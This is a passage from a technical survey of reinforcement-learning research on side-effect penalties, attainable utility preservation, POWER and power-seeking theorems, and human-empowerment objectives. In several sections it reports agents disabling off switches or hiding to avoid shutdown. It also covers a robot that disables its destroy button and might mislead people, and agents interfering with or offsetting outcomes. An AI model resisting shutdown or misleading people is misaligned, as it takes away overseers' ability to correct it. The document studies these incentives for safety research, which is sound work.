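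*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that, in a simulated water maze, auxiliary classification tasks improve the final policies but slow early learning.

### What the features contain and what the policy uses

Better performance does not show what the features encode. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, examined the features of two networks that had learned to solve the same maze. One used DQN, which learns action values and uses them to choose actions. The other used PPO, which trains a policy directly and has a critic that shares the policy's features. The networks were otherwise identical.

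The DQN network learned similar features for states with the same role in the task's structure, such as matching junctions in mirror-image branches. The PPO network learned similar features for states with the same best action. A value-based method that learned from its own current behaviour, as PPO does, gave the same pattern as DQN, which suggests that the training objective matters more than how the data are collected. PPO's critic shared its features but was less accurate, so sharing features with a critic does not guarantee that they are organised by value. Because the maze had a single goal, the experiment could not separate a goal-agnostic component from the value of that goal.

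In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies trained only to imitate actions. They fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's features, to a score that was zero throughout failed attempts and rose toward 1 as successful ones neared completion. For the policy Pi0.5, the best probe explained 74 per cent of the variation in the score on tasks it had trained on and 55 per cent on new tasks, so some of the signal is shared across tasks.

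But much of this information was evidently available in the images, so the policy may not be its source. Probes on DINOv2 and CLIP, general image networks that do not control robots, explained 69 and 67 per cent on familiar tasks and 51 per cent on new ones. Even a random projection, which involves no learning, reached 56 per cent on familiar tasks and 39 per cent on new ones.

A network can represent a feature that doesn't affect what the agent does. Suppose a policy computes a preference for each action as a weighted sum of features, and its choice depends only on the differences between preferences. A survival feature then affects the choice only if its weights differ between actions. If the weights are equal, the feature changes every preference by the same amount, so the choice stays the same, however easily a probe can read the feature.

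Zhang and colleagues did use their probe to change behaviour. At each decision, a selector sampled 16 action sequences from Pi0.5, tried the beginning of each in a simulator and picked one. This raised success at pushing a plate from 26.7 to 44.3 per cent. The selector used the simulator's reward and success data as well as the probe, so the gain does not come from the probe alone. Because the selector is separate from the policy, the result shows that one can use the probe's signal to choose better actions, but not that Pi0.5 already does so.

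*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that giving pixel control too much weight when training UNREAL could bias the shared features toward whatever changes the image most, and so indirectly draw the agent to highly random states. One could test this conjecture by suppressing the features that track visual change in a trained agent, keeping its task the same, and checking whether it spends less time in those states.

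## Reachability as a penalty and as an aim, from 2018

The extra values that UNREAL learns affect its behaviour only through shared features. From 2018, researchers put values for many goals directly into the reward to prevent side effects, which are unnecessary changes to the world that the designer did not think to forbid. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way. A broken vase puts many other goals out of reach, so a drop in the values for those goals can reveal the damage even if the designer's reward doesn't mention vases.

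### Counting what becomes harder to reach

An older method penalises an agent that can no longer return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that this penalty ignores the size of the damage. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette receives the full penalty for breaking them, so the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid damaging the rest of the kitchen.

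Their alternative looks at every state the agent might want to reach. The reachability R(s,g) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps that the best policy takes from s to g. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state b, which represents what would have happened by default:

penalty = average over g of max(R(b,g) − R(s,g), 0)

This penalty, called relative reachability, counts every state that has become harder to reach and ignores those that have become easier. The agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how much task reward offsets a given loss of reachability.

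In one test, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The quickest path pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer path pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it. Both paths make the starting state unreachable, so the older penalty was the same for both, and the agent took the quickest path. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

### What would have happened otherwise

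The choice of baseline turned out to be difficult. Krakovna and colleagues compared three.

| Baseline | The state in which | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the agent began | The agent prevents changes that it did not cause |
| Inaction | the world would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world would be if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent overlooks delayed effects |

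To test the first fault, they simulated a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The relative reachability agent with the starting state as its baseline therefore took the sushi off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

The second fault appeared when a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earned a reward for removing it. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so saving it counts as a departure from that baseline. The agent removed the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. This behaviour, called offsetting, occurred with discounted reachability but not with undiscounted reachability, which penalises only irreversible losses.

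Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. It avoids offsetting because the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for the break. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline, then compare the two futures.

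Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this remedy is incomplete. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning, although that baseline had produced offsetting in their earlier tests. The two problems are closely related, since closing the door also undoes an effect of the agent's own action, and a baseline that removes every reason to undo such effects also removes the reason to close the door.

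Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling it. Staying on the road would be a better baseline, but such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general. The 2020 paper argues that a baseline doesn't have to be safe, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause.

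### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced the states to be reached with arbitrary auxiliary reward functions, which have nothing to do with the task. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s,a), the best return it could get for that reward after taking action a. With ∅ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation, or AUP, gives the agent the reward

R(s,a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s,∅)]

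The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This version requires the auxiliary rewards to be positive.

Suppose the agent in the five-state world is at D and can either stay or step into the pit. The auxiliary rewards are the five goals, equally weighted, with γ = 0.9. The first three columns of numbers use the scores from the original table of goal values.

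| Goal | Score at D | Score at P | Change | Change in action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.729 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.81 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Average | 0.942 | 0.200 | −0.742 | −0.668 |
| Average absolute change | | | 0.742 | 0.708 |

With these scores, the average absolute change is 0.742. This equals the drop in the goal-agnostic component, from 0.942 to 0.200, because no goal's score increases.

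AUP itself compares actions, so the last column compares entering the pit with staying at D. Staying delays reaching the pit by one step, so entering now raises the value for goal P from 0.9 to 1. This gain reduces the fall in the average value to 0.668 but increases the average absolute change to 0.708. Relative reachability leaves out the gain and gives 0.688. After AUP's division, the penalty is 0.816λ. If entering the pit also earned a task reward of 1, the agent would still enter unless λ was above about 1.23.

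The change in the average and the average absolute change can differ much more. States B and D both have an average of 0.942, but moving from B to D takes an agent farther from A and B and nearer to D and P. The average absolute change is 0.116, while the goal-agnostic component doesn't change. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to penalising a loss of empowerment. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same even though some states had become unreachable. This kind of penalty therefore needs the value for each goal, not only the average.

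### Why gains cost something too

Turner and co-authors penalise an agent for becoming more capable because its designers must be able to correct it. Suppose the agent predicts that they will switch it off unless it hides. Hiding raises the value it can attain for nearly every auxiliary reward, compared with being off. A penalty for losses alone would leave the agent free to hide, but a penalty for absolute changes counts the gain as an impact.

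Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases in reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both increases and decreases left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing increases can also hinder desirable changes.

Absolute changes are not enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the measured impact of disabling it at once is only 1. A comparison with being switched off would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ = 0.996 used in their experiments. Their one-step agent failed the test for this reason.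 Comparing simulated futures restores the larger penalty.

### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

In the small grids of the 2019 experiments, each auxiliary reward assigned a random number to every state. Five such rewards were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. If optimal values for different rewards were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of rewards to find one that protected the crate. Turner and colleagues therefore took the result as evidence that these values are correlated.

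SafeLife is a much harder test, with billions of states instead of dozens. It takes place on a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, as in Conway's Game of Life. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) judged that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP there with a single auxiliary reward:

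1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. From the images it saw, an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, learned to reduce each image to one number. This number was the auxiliary reward.
2. For a million steps, another network learned the action values for that reward.
3. With this network frozen, the agent learned the task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

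The tasks reward the agent for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns have no effect on the reward but are easy to destroy. The side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from those that would have developed without the agent. The comparison is with PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
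|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

An agent with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than an AUP agent in the second and fourth tasks, where nothing changes by itself, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned none.

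The AUP results depend on the randomly generated environments, and the researchers tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In a separate comparison of settings for the first task, the standard version of AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, not 28 per cent.

### Are optimal values correlated?

Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers optimal value for a wide range of rewards, so one reward can detect damage that matters for many others. They add that such a correlation between value functions might explain why Schaul and colleagues could learn regularities across them.

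The five-state world shows how this could happen. Across all five states, the values for goals A and D have a correlation of 0.94. Without the pit as a starting state, the correlation is −0.84, because moving toward one goal means moving away from the other, so the positive correlation comes entirely from the pit. The values for a single goal chosen at random would show the fall into the pit four times out of five, but they would be a poor guide to which cell is best in general. AUP may therefore need the values for different goals to be correlated only in what irreversible actions destroy, which is a weaker condition than ranking ordinary states similarly.

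The SafeLife experiment does not measure the correlation directly. The auxiliary reward was also not wholly arbitrary, because the autoencoder had learned from images of the game. Turner and colleagues also tried a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. With this reward, AUP caused 48 per cent fewer side effects than PPO when new cells appeared at random, but it made little difference in the other tasks. AUP also learned the first task faster than PPO, which suggests that the penalty may have helped training in some way unrelated to preserving options.

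Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results, which surprised the researchers because extra rewards had helped in the small grids. By their description, though, the autoencoder still produced only one number in these runs, so the extra rewards would have been copies or rescaled versions of the first. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of using several different rewards, and errors in learning the values may explain it better.

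### Options as something to seek

Krakovna and colleagues derived an incentive to avoid side effects from the assumption that people will want the agent to do something else later, in the same environment. After its current task, the agent will get an unknown goal, and every state is equally likely to be that goal. At each step before the current task ends, it therefore receives an extra reward of

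β(1 − γ) × average over g of V*(s,g)

Here V*(s,g) is the average of γᴺ, as in relative reachability. If the task ends in s, the factor 1 − γ disappears. The extra reward is the goal-agnostic component, apart from this factor and slightly different discounting. They estimated it with the kind of network Schaul and colleagues had proposed.

In the five-state world, adding this average would lead an agent with no other task to C, and subtracting it would lead the agent into the pit. To limit impact, designers therefore penalize *change* from a baseline, as AUP does.

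An agent that seeks options also has a reason to interfere. In the restaurant, the agent with the added average took the sushi from the belt in every episode. The paper gives an exact condition for a simple case in which the world moves irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent stops it. The agent gains by stopping the change whenever the weight on the first state as a goal is more than 1 − γ times the weight on the second, which is one tenth of the second weight at γ = 0.9.

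To prevent this, the researchers gave the agent credit only for goals that were also achievable by default. In a world without chance, the value for each goal becomes the smaller of V*(s,g) and V*(b,g), where b is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. For an agent that would stay at D by default, the average is then 0.868 at D and 0.18 in the pit. The difference, 0.688, is the relative reachability penalty calculated above. The paper proves that, in worlds without chance, the two methods always give the same incentives and this filter removes the incentive to interfere. So the same values can make an agent take the sushi or leave it, depending on how the designer uses them.

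*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) similarly treats side effects as a game in which a person tells the agent its goal only after some time. Until then, the agent maximises its expected performance over the plausible goals. The thesis also contains the theorems on power-seeking. Turner does not claim that AUP reliably prevents power-seeking.

### Preserving a person's options

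All these methods measure what the agent itself can do. If a robot locks a door and keeps the key, its own options hardly change, but a person without a key may lose many. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead have a robot maximise a measure of human power. The robot does not try to guess what the person wants. For each possible goal g, it estimates V(s,g), the probability that the person would achieve g from state s, given a model of human habits and mistakes. The person's power, in bits, is

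W(s) = log₂ [sum over g of V(s,g)^ζ]

If ζ = 1, the sum is the number of goals times the average of V(s,g) over goals, so W ranks states in the same order as that average. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 to favour reliable control. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

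Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), keeps this form but derives it from a list of axioms. The measure of individual power is

I(s) = log₂ [sum over g of C(s,g)^ζ]

where C is the discounted probability of achieving the goal. One axiom requires that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, which implies ζ > 1. Another requires that the power a person has in two unrelated situations adds up, which leads to the logarithm. For a person who always takes the shortest path in the five-state world, with ζ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1.98 bits at C, 1.93 at B and D, 1.78 at A and 0 in the pit. This is the same order as the row averages.

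For several people h, the robot combines their individual powers into

P(s) = −log₂ [sum over h of 2^(−ξI(s))]

where I(s) is the power of person h and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with little power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, so P is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P becomes negative however much power the other gains. The robot then maximises a long-term version of P, which also favours steady and predictable levels of power.

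In the 2025 paper's experiment, a person stood behind a locked door in a small grid. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

A robot that aims to keep people capable may still resist being shut down. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It may disable the pause button too if its help is valuable enough. AUP is meant to discourage such resistance by penalising gains in ability, but here the resistance follows from the aim of keeping people capable. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would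 help them achieve more.

### When the estimate is wrong

The clearest evidence on errors comes from the 2020 study of future tasks, which compared exact values with learned ones. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, or acts of interference for sushi. In the last two columns, the agent collects coins and can wedge two or three boxes against walls.

| Agent | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
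|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact values, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Learned values, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The learned values still prevented most of the damage, and the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. But the learned values made the agent less reliable, even in these tiny worlds. Estimation error may not explain the whole difference, because the learned agents also used a lower discount factor and a looser requirement for completing the task.

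Errors in the value estimates tend to make an AUP agent too passive, because the penalty uses absolute changes, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the estimates for acting and for doing nothing have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, a harmless action appears to change each auxiliary value by 1.13σ on average. Doing nothing is the baseline, so its penalty is always zero. Averaging over more auxiliary rewards doesn't remove this bias. But if the network hasn't learned that an action is irreversible, the penalty may be too small to prevent it.

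When an agent maximises an estimate, overestimates matter most, because the agent tends to choose the states it overrates. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" if the robot's model of the world or of human behaviour is convenient but wrong. Their robot therefore chooses actions with some randomness, favouring those with higher estimates, rather than always taking the highest. This limits how far it can exploit a flawed measure, but it also means the robot sometimes takes actions that it estimates to be worse for people.

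The effect of a penalty depends heavily on its weight, λ. In SafeLife, raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running and allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of the auxiliary action values. It provides guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so the designer does not have to guess the right λ in advance. The designer still has to define which outcomes are undesirable, a step that AUP's random rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

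## How far ahead the agent looks, from 2019

Most of the worked examples so far use a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Changing γ affects both the size of the goal-agnostic component and what it measures. When γ is close to 0, the component counts what the agent can do at the next step. When γ is close to 1, it shows only losses that the agent can never undo. Turner and colleagues worked out these limits for POWER. More recent experiments have tested how well learned value functions work over long horizons.

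### From next-step options to permanent losses

In the five-state world, POWER equals the row average if one equally likely goal gives the only reward.

| γ | A | B | C | D | Pit | Largest gap between neighbouring cells | Drop from D to the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.742 |
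| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.794 |
| near 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

As in the earlier formula, each entry is a weighted average of the shares of states the agent can reach within one step, two steps and so on, with γ setting the weights. Near γ = 0, almost all the weight is on the first step, in which the agent can reach two states from A, three from B, C or D, and one from the pit. Near γ = 1, the weight is spread over so many steps that the entry depends almost entirely on how many states the agent can ever reach.

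The state term, which is shared across goals, accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the table of goal values near γ = 0, 31 per cent at 0.5, 70 per cent at 0.9 and 76 per cent near 1. It makes up more of the value function as the horizon grows, but it distinguishes fewer states, and in the limit it separates only the pit from the cells.

### Limits on how POWER can vary

The formula for POWER can't be evaluated directly at γ = 0, where it divides by zero, or at γ = 1, where total reward can be infinite. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER still has a limit at both values. It is Lipschitz continuous in γ, meaning that changing γ by δ changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of δ. This holds because the share of discounted time a policy spends in each state changes smoothly with γ, and only finitely many policies need considering in a finite world.

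If one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it therefore also has more when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the world. In an earlier example, X leads directly to two rooms, while Y leads to three rooms at the end of a five-cell corridor. With uniform rewards, X has more POWER at γ = 0.9, but Y overtakes it at about 0.92. With a 50-cell corridor, Y overtakes X only at about 0.992.

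The earlier bound of 1 − γ on the difference in POWER between neighbouring states was for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards between b and c, it becomes

(c − b)(1 − γ)

To see why, call the two states s and s′, and suppose s has more POWER. An agent at s′ can move to s and then do whatever it would have done from there. The move takes one step, which has a weight of 1 − γ, and the reward on that step is at least b. So

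POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ POWER(s)

Rearranging this gives the bound, because POWER(s) is at most c. Repeating the argument for states n steps apart gives a bound of (c − b)(1 − γⁿ). At γ = 0.9, this hardly limits how much POWER can differ between states 50 steps apart, but at γ = 0.999 the difference is at most 5 per cent of the range of rewards.

### Where an agent can settle

At γ = 1, POWER depends only on recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. If the agent walks to B and stays there, B's share is 1, however long the walk took. If it alternates between B and C forever, each has a share of one half.

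For a given reward function, the agent does best with the distribution that has the highest average reward. POWER is the average of that highest value over reward functions. All four cells in the five-state world offer the same distributions, so they have equal POWER. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each cell's POWER is 5/6, the expected maximum of five rewards, and the pit's is 1/2.

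Turner and colleagues extend this to states with different options. If the distributions available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 for most ways of assigning the rewards to states. A copy is the same set after swapping the labels of some states. It can leave out distributions that are never uniquely the best, such as the one produced by alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either.

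### Where optimal agents tend to end up

A related theorem is about the behaviour of average-optimal policies, which achieve the highest possible long-run average reward. Suppose an agent can settle into either of two sets of recurrent state distributions, and the larger contains a copy of the smaller. If these sets don't share states with each other or with the agent's other useful options, then for most assignments of rewards, the average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The proof swaps rewards between matching states, which turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger.

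For example, suppose an agent can go left to a dead end or right to a hall with three rooms, and can stay in any room but not in the hall. With independent uniform rewards, the hall has a POWER of 3/4 and the dead end 1/2, whatever γ is. Near γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards in the hall and the dead end, so it goes right half the time. Near γ = 1, it goes right whenever one of the rooms has a higher reward than the dead end, which happens three quarters of the time. The difference in POWER is the same in both cases, but it affects a far-sighted agent's choice more.

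Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but replacing its score with an arbitrary reward for each state. If the player is about to meet a ghost on the left, going left leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while going right leaves thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. For most assignments of rewards, average-optimal policies therefore don't go left.

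This result is only about dying immediately, and an average-optimal player might still choose to die later. In the paper's version of the game, the final screen shows the positions at the moment of death, so later deaths lead to different states, and staying alive keeps those options open too. The theorem also doesn't describe the route the agent takes. For most rewards, a robot won't stop forever in the middle of a particular room, but it may well pass through. It can't pass through a shutdown state, because it can't leave.

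Turner and colleagues infer that average-optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. The theorems themselves cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes fully. They do not establish how the probabilities at γ = 1 relate to those at values of γ just below 1.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

An agent does not always go where it has the most POWER. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the expected best of three rewards. Going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, the expected best of two, and both of those options are also available from the north state. Yet going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for north-east, because going north is a detour unless its extra option is the best of the three.

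POWER depends on how much the agent gains from the extra option, while the probability depends only on how often that option is worth having. So even an optimal agent with a known goal can often avoid the state with the highest average value. The two measures agree at a fork where the actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common in worlds with irreversible actions.

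### Fewer high points, smaller differences

Researchers computed POWER for every cell in several grid mazes, using independent uniform rewards and optimal policies. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it varied little between junctions. At γ = 0.99, it was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. A larger, irregular grid of 220 cells gave a similar result when γ rose from 0.1 to 0.99.

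These results are compatible with the bound, which forces neighbouring cells toward equal POWER as γ approaches 1. In the maps that compared discount factors, the colour scale runs from the lowest POWER in the maze to the highest, separately for each γ, so the maps show how the cells compare with one another but not how large the differences are.

A small maze shows both effects. It has a junction with three dead-end side rooms and a seven-cell corridor leading away from it. Each of the 11 cells is equally likely to be the goal. The second corridor cell from the junction has the shortest average distance to the other cells. In the last two columns, 0 is the lowest POWER in the maze and 1 is the highest.

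| Cell | POWER, γ = 0.01 | POWER, γ = 0.99 | Relative to the maze, γ = 0.01 | Relative to the maze, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.455 | 0.981 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Second corridor cell | 0.275 | 0.985 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Far end of the corridor | 0.183 | 0.963 | 0 | 0 |

The second corridor cell overtakes the junction at about γ = 0.74, but its lead at γ = 0.99 is less than 0.004. When γ is near 1, γᵈ⁻¹ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)(d − 1), so the ranking depends on the average distance to the goals, and the factor 1 − γ makes every difference small.

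The researchers suggested that this concentration could lead far-sighted agents to compete for the same few places. The ranking alone is weak evidence for that. Multiplying a difference in POWER by γ/(1 − γ) converts it to total discounted reward and cancels the factor 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, the second corridor cell's advantage over the junction therefore approaches 0.36, about a third of the reward for one step at the goal. A far-sighted agent that expects to spend hundreds of steps at the goal has little reason to compete for so small a gain. It would have a much stronger reason if a rival could shut it out permanently.

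All these comparisons change γ but keep the distribution of rewards fixed. Changing the rewards too can cancel the effect of changing γ. Turner and colleagues show that for any reward function and discount factor, there is another reward function with the same optimal policies and values at a different discount factor γ′. The new reward for each state is its old optimal value minus γ′ times the best expected old value at the next step. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.9. At γ′ = 0.5, the equivalent rewards are 5 at A, 4 at B, 3.6 at C, 3.24 at D and 0 in the pit. These rewards rise toward A, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead behaves as if far-sighted.

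### Long horizons in learned critics

Small errors in a critic can hide the direction of a distant goal, and changing γ helps only up to a point. For a goal 100 steps away, moving one step farther away lowers the score most at γ = 0.99, by 0.0037. A lower γ makes the score at that distance almost zero, while a higher γ reduces the effect of one extra step. Falling into a trap at γ = 0.99 would lower the score from 0.37 to zero, a drop a hundred times as large. The values from a critic with errors of about 0.01 could therefore reveal the trap but not the direction of the goal, and so appear more goal-agnostic than the true values.

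Errors can also grow with the horizon. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a mistake sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step and there is no discounting, so small differences in value can't explain a failure. They compared a version of DQN that learns from one step at a time with one that learns from 64. The one-step version had a similar error on each update but much larger errors in its final values, which grew with distance from the goal.

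If every update adds an error of ε in the same direction, the errors can add up to 4,096ε with one-step learning, compared with 64ε when each update covers 64 steps. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues also trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps, and four standard methods failed completely at the hardest task, which involved eight cubes. Methods that shortened the horizon did better, but none mastered all four tasks.

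Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with a critic that learns distances to goals. In a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, the success rate was 0 per cent with one-step updates, 1.7 per cent when every update covered 50 steps, and 26.5 per cent with a mixture of single steps and longer stretches of random length. But longer updates partly reflect what the recorded agent did rather than the best it could have done. An average over goals computed from such a critic would depend on the recorded behaviour as well as on the agent's options.

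Training on distant goals can also weaken a policy's response to nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained policies on recordings, using states reached later in the same recording as goals. In tests, a planner with full knowledge of the task gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals. Policies that only imitated the recorded actions did much worse if their training had included more distant goals, even though the test subgoals were just as close. The drop was smaller for policies that also used a value function.

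Their explanation combines two effects, the shrinking difference in value between actions and a loss of information about which action to take. For example, a robot can put three objects in place in six different orders, so the final arrangement doesn't show which object it moved first. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for policies that weight recorded actions by their estimated value,

average squared distance from β ≤ average of Δ²/(8α²) + I(A; G | S)

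β is the recorded behaviour averaged over goals, and distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions. Δ is the difference in value between the best and worst recorded actions, and α controls how strongly values affect the policy. The last term is how much knowing the goal helps predict the recorded action once the state is known. If both terms are small, the policy must be close to β.

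This goal-agnostic behaviour need not lead toward states with high POWER. If the recorded robot usually walked into a corner, β would lead there too. In the experiments, training on more distant goals made the chosen actions less sensitive to small changes in the goal and more sensitive to changes in the state, even when the goal was close. Zhou and colleagues then trained policies to match how a policy for nearby goals responded to changes in the state. The success rate rose from 4 to 30 per cent on a task with three cubes and from 40 to 57 per cent with two, which suggests that the loss of sensitivity was part of the problem.

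## Which goals count, and how often, from 2021

Cell C ranks first in the five-state world partly because every state is equally likely to be the goal. A different goal prior can put a different state first. The table below keeps γ at 0.9 and varies the weight on the pit as a goal, with the remaining weight split equally among the four cells.

| Weight on the pit | A | B | C | D | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
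| 0 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

D overtakes C once the pit has more than about 32 per cent of the weight, because D is next to the pit and an agent there can still reach the other cells. With all the weight on the pit, D and the pit tie. If the reward for the present state also counts, the pit ranks first even though it offers no choices.

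### One vote for each permutation

In 2021, Turner and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing states under a family of priors. The family starts from any prior over rewards and includes every prior made by permuting the rewards among the states. This set is called the orbit of the original prior. To compare two states, they counted how many priors in the orbit give each state more POWER than the other.

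For example, the prior with half the weight on the pit and an eighth on each cell has an orbit of five members, one for each state that could have the large weight.

| State with half the weight | C | D | Pit | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.938 | 0.893 | 0.125 | B |
| B | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.125 | C |
| C | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.125 | C |
| D | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.125 | C |
| Pit | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.5 | D |

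C beats D by four votes to one, and D beats the pit by five to none. The method works even for a single known goal. For example, if the original prior puts all its weight on the pit, the orbit consists of the five single-goal priors, and D wins four votes against the pit and ties on the fifth.

Some priors have only one member in their orbit because permuting them changes nothing. This is true of priors with equal weights and of priors under which rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. A result that holds for "most" of such an orbit holds for the prior itself.

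### Why more options win the vote

The earlier result about copied options at γ = 1 has a version that holds for every γ. This version compares futures (the discounted occupancies under each policy) instead of long-run shares of time. If one state's futures include a copy of another's, then in every orbit at least as many priors favour the first state as favour the second. A copy counts only if it can be made by swapping the labels of states in pairs.

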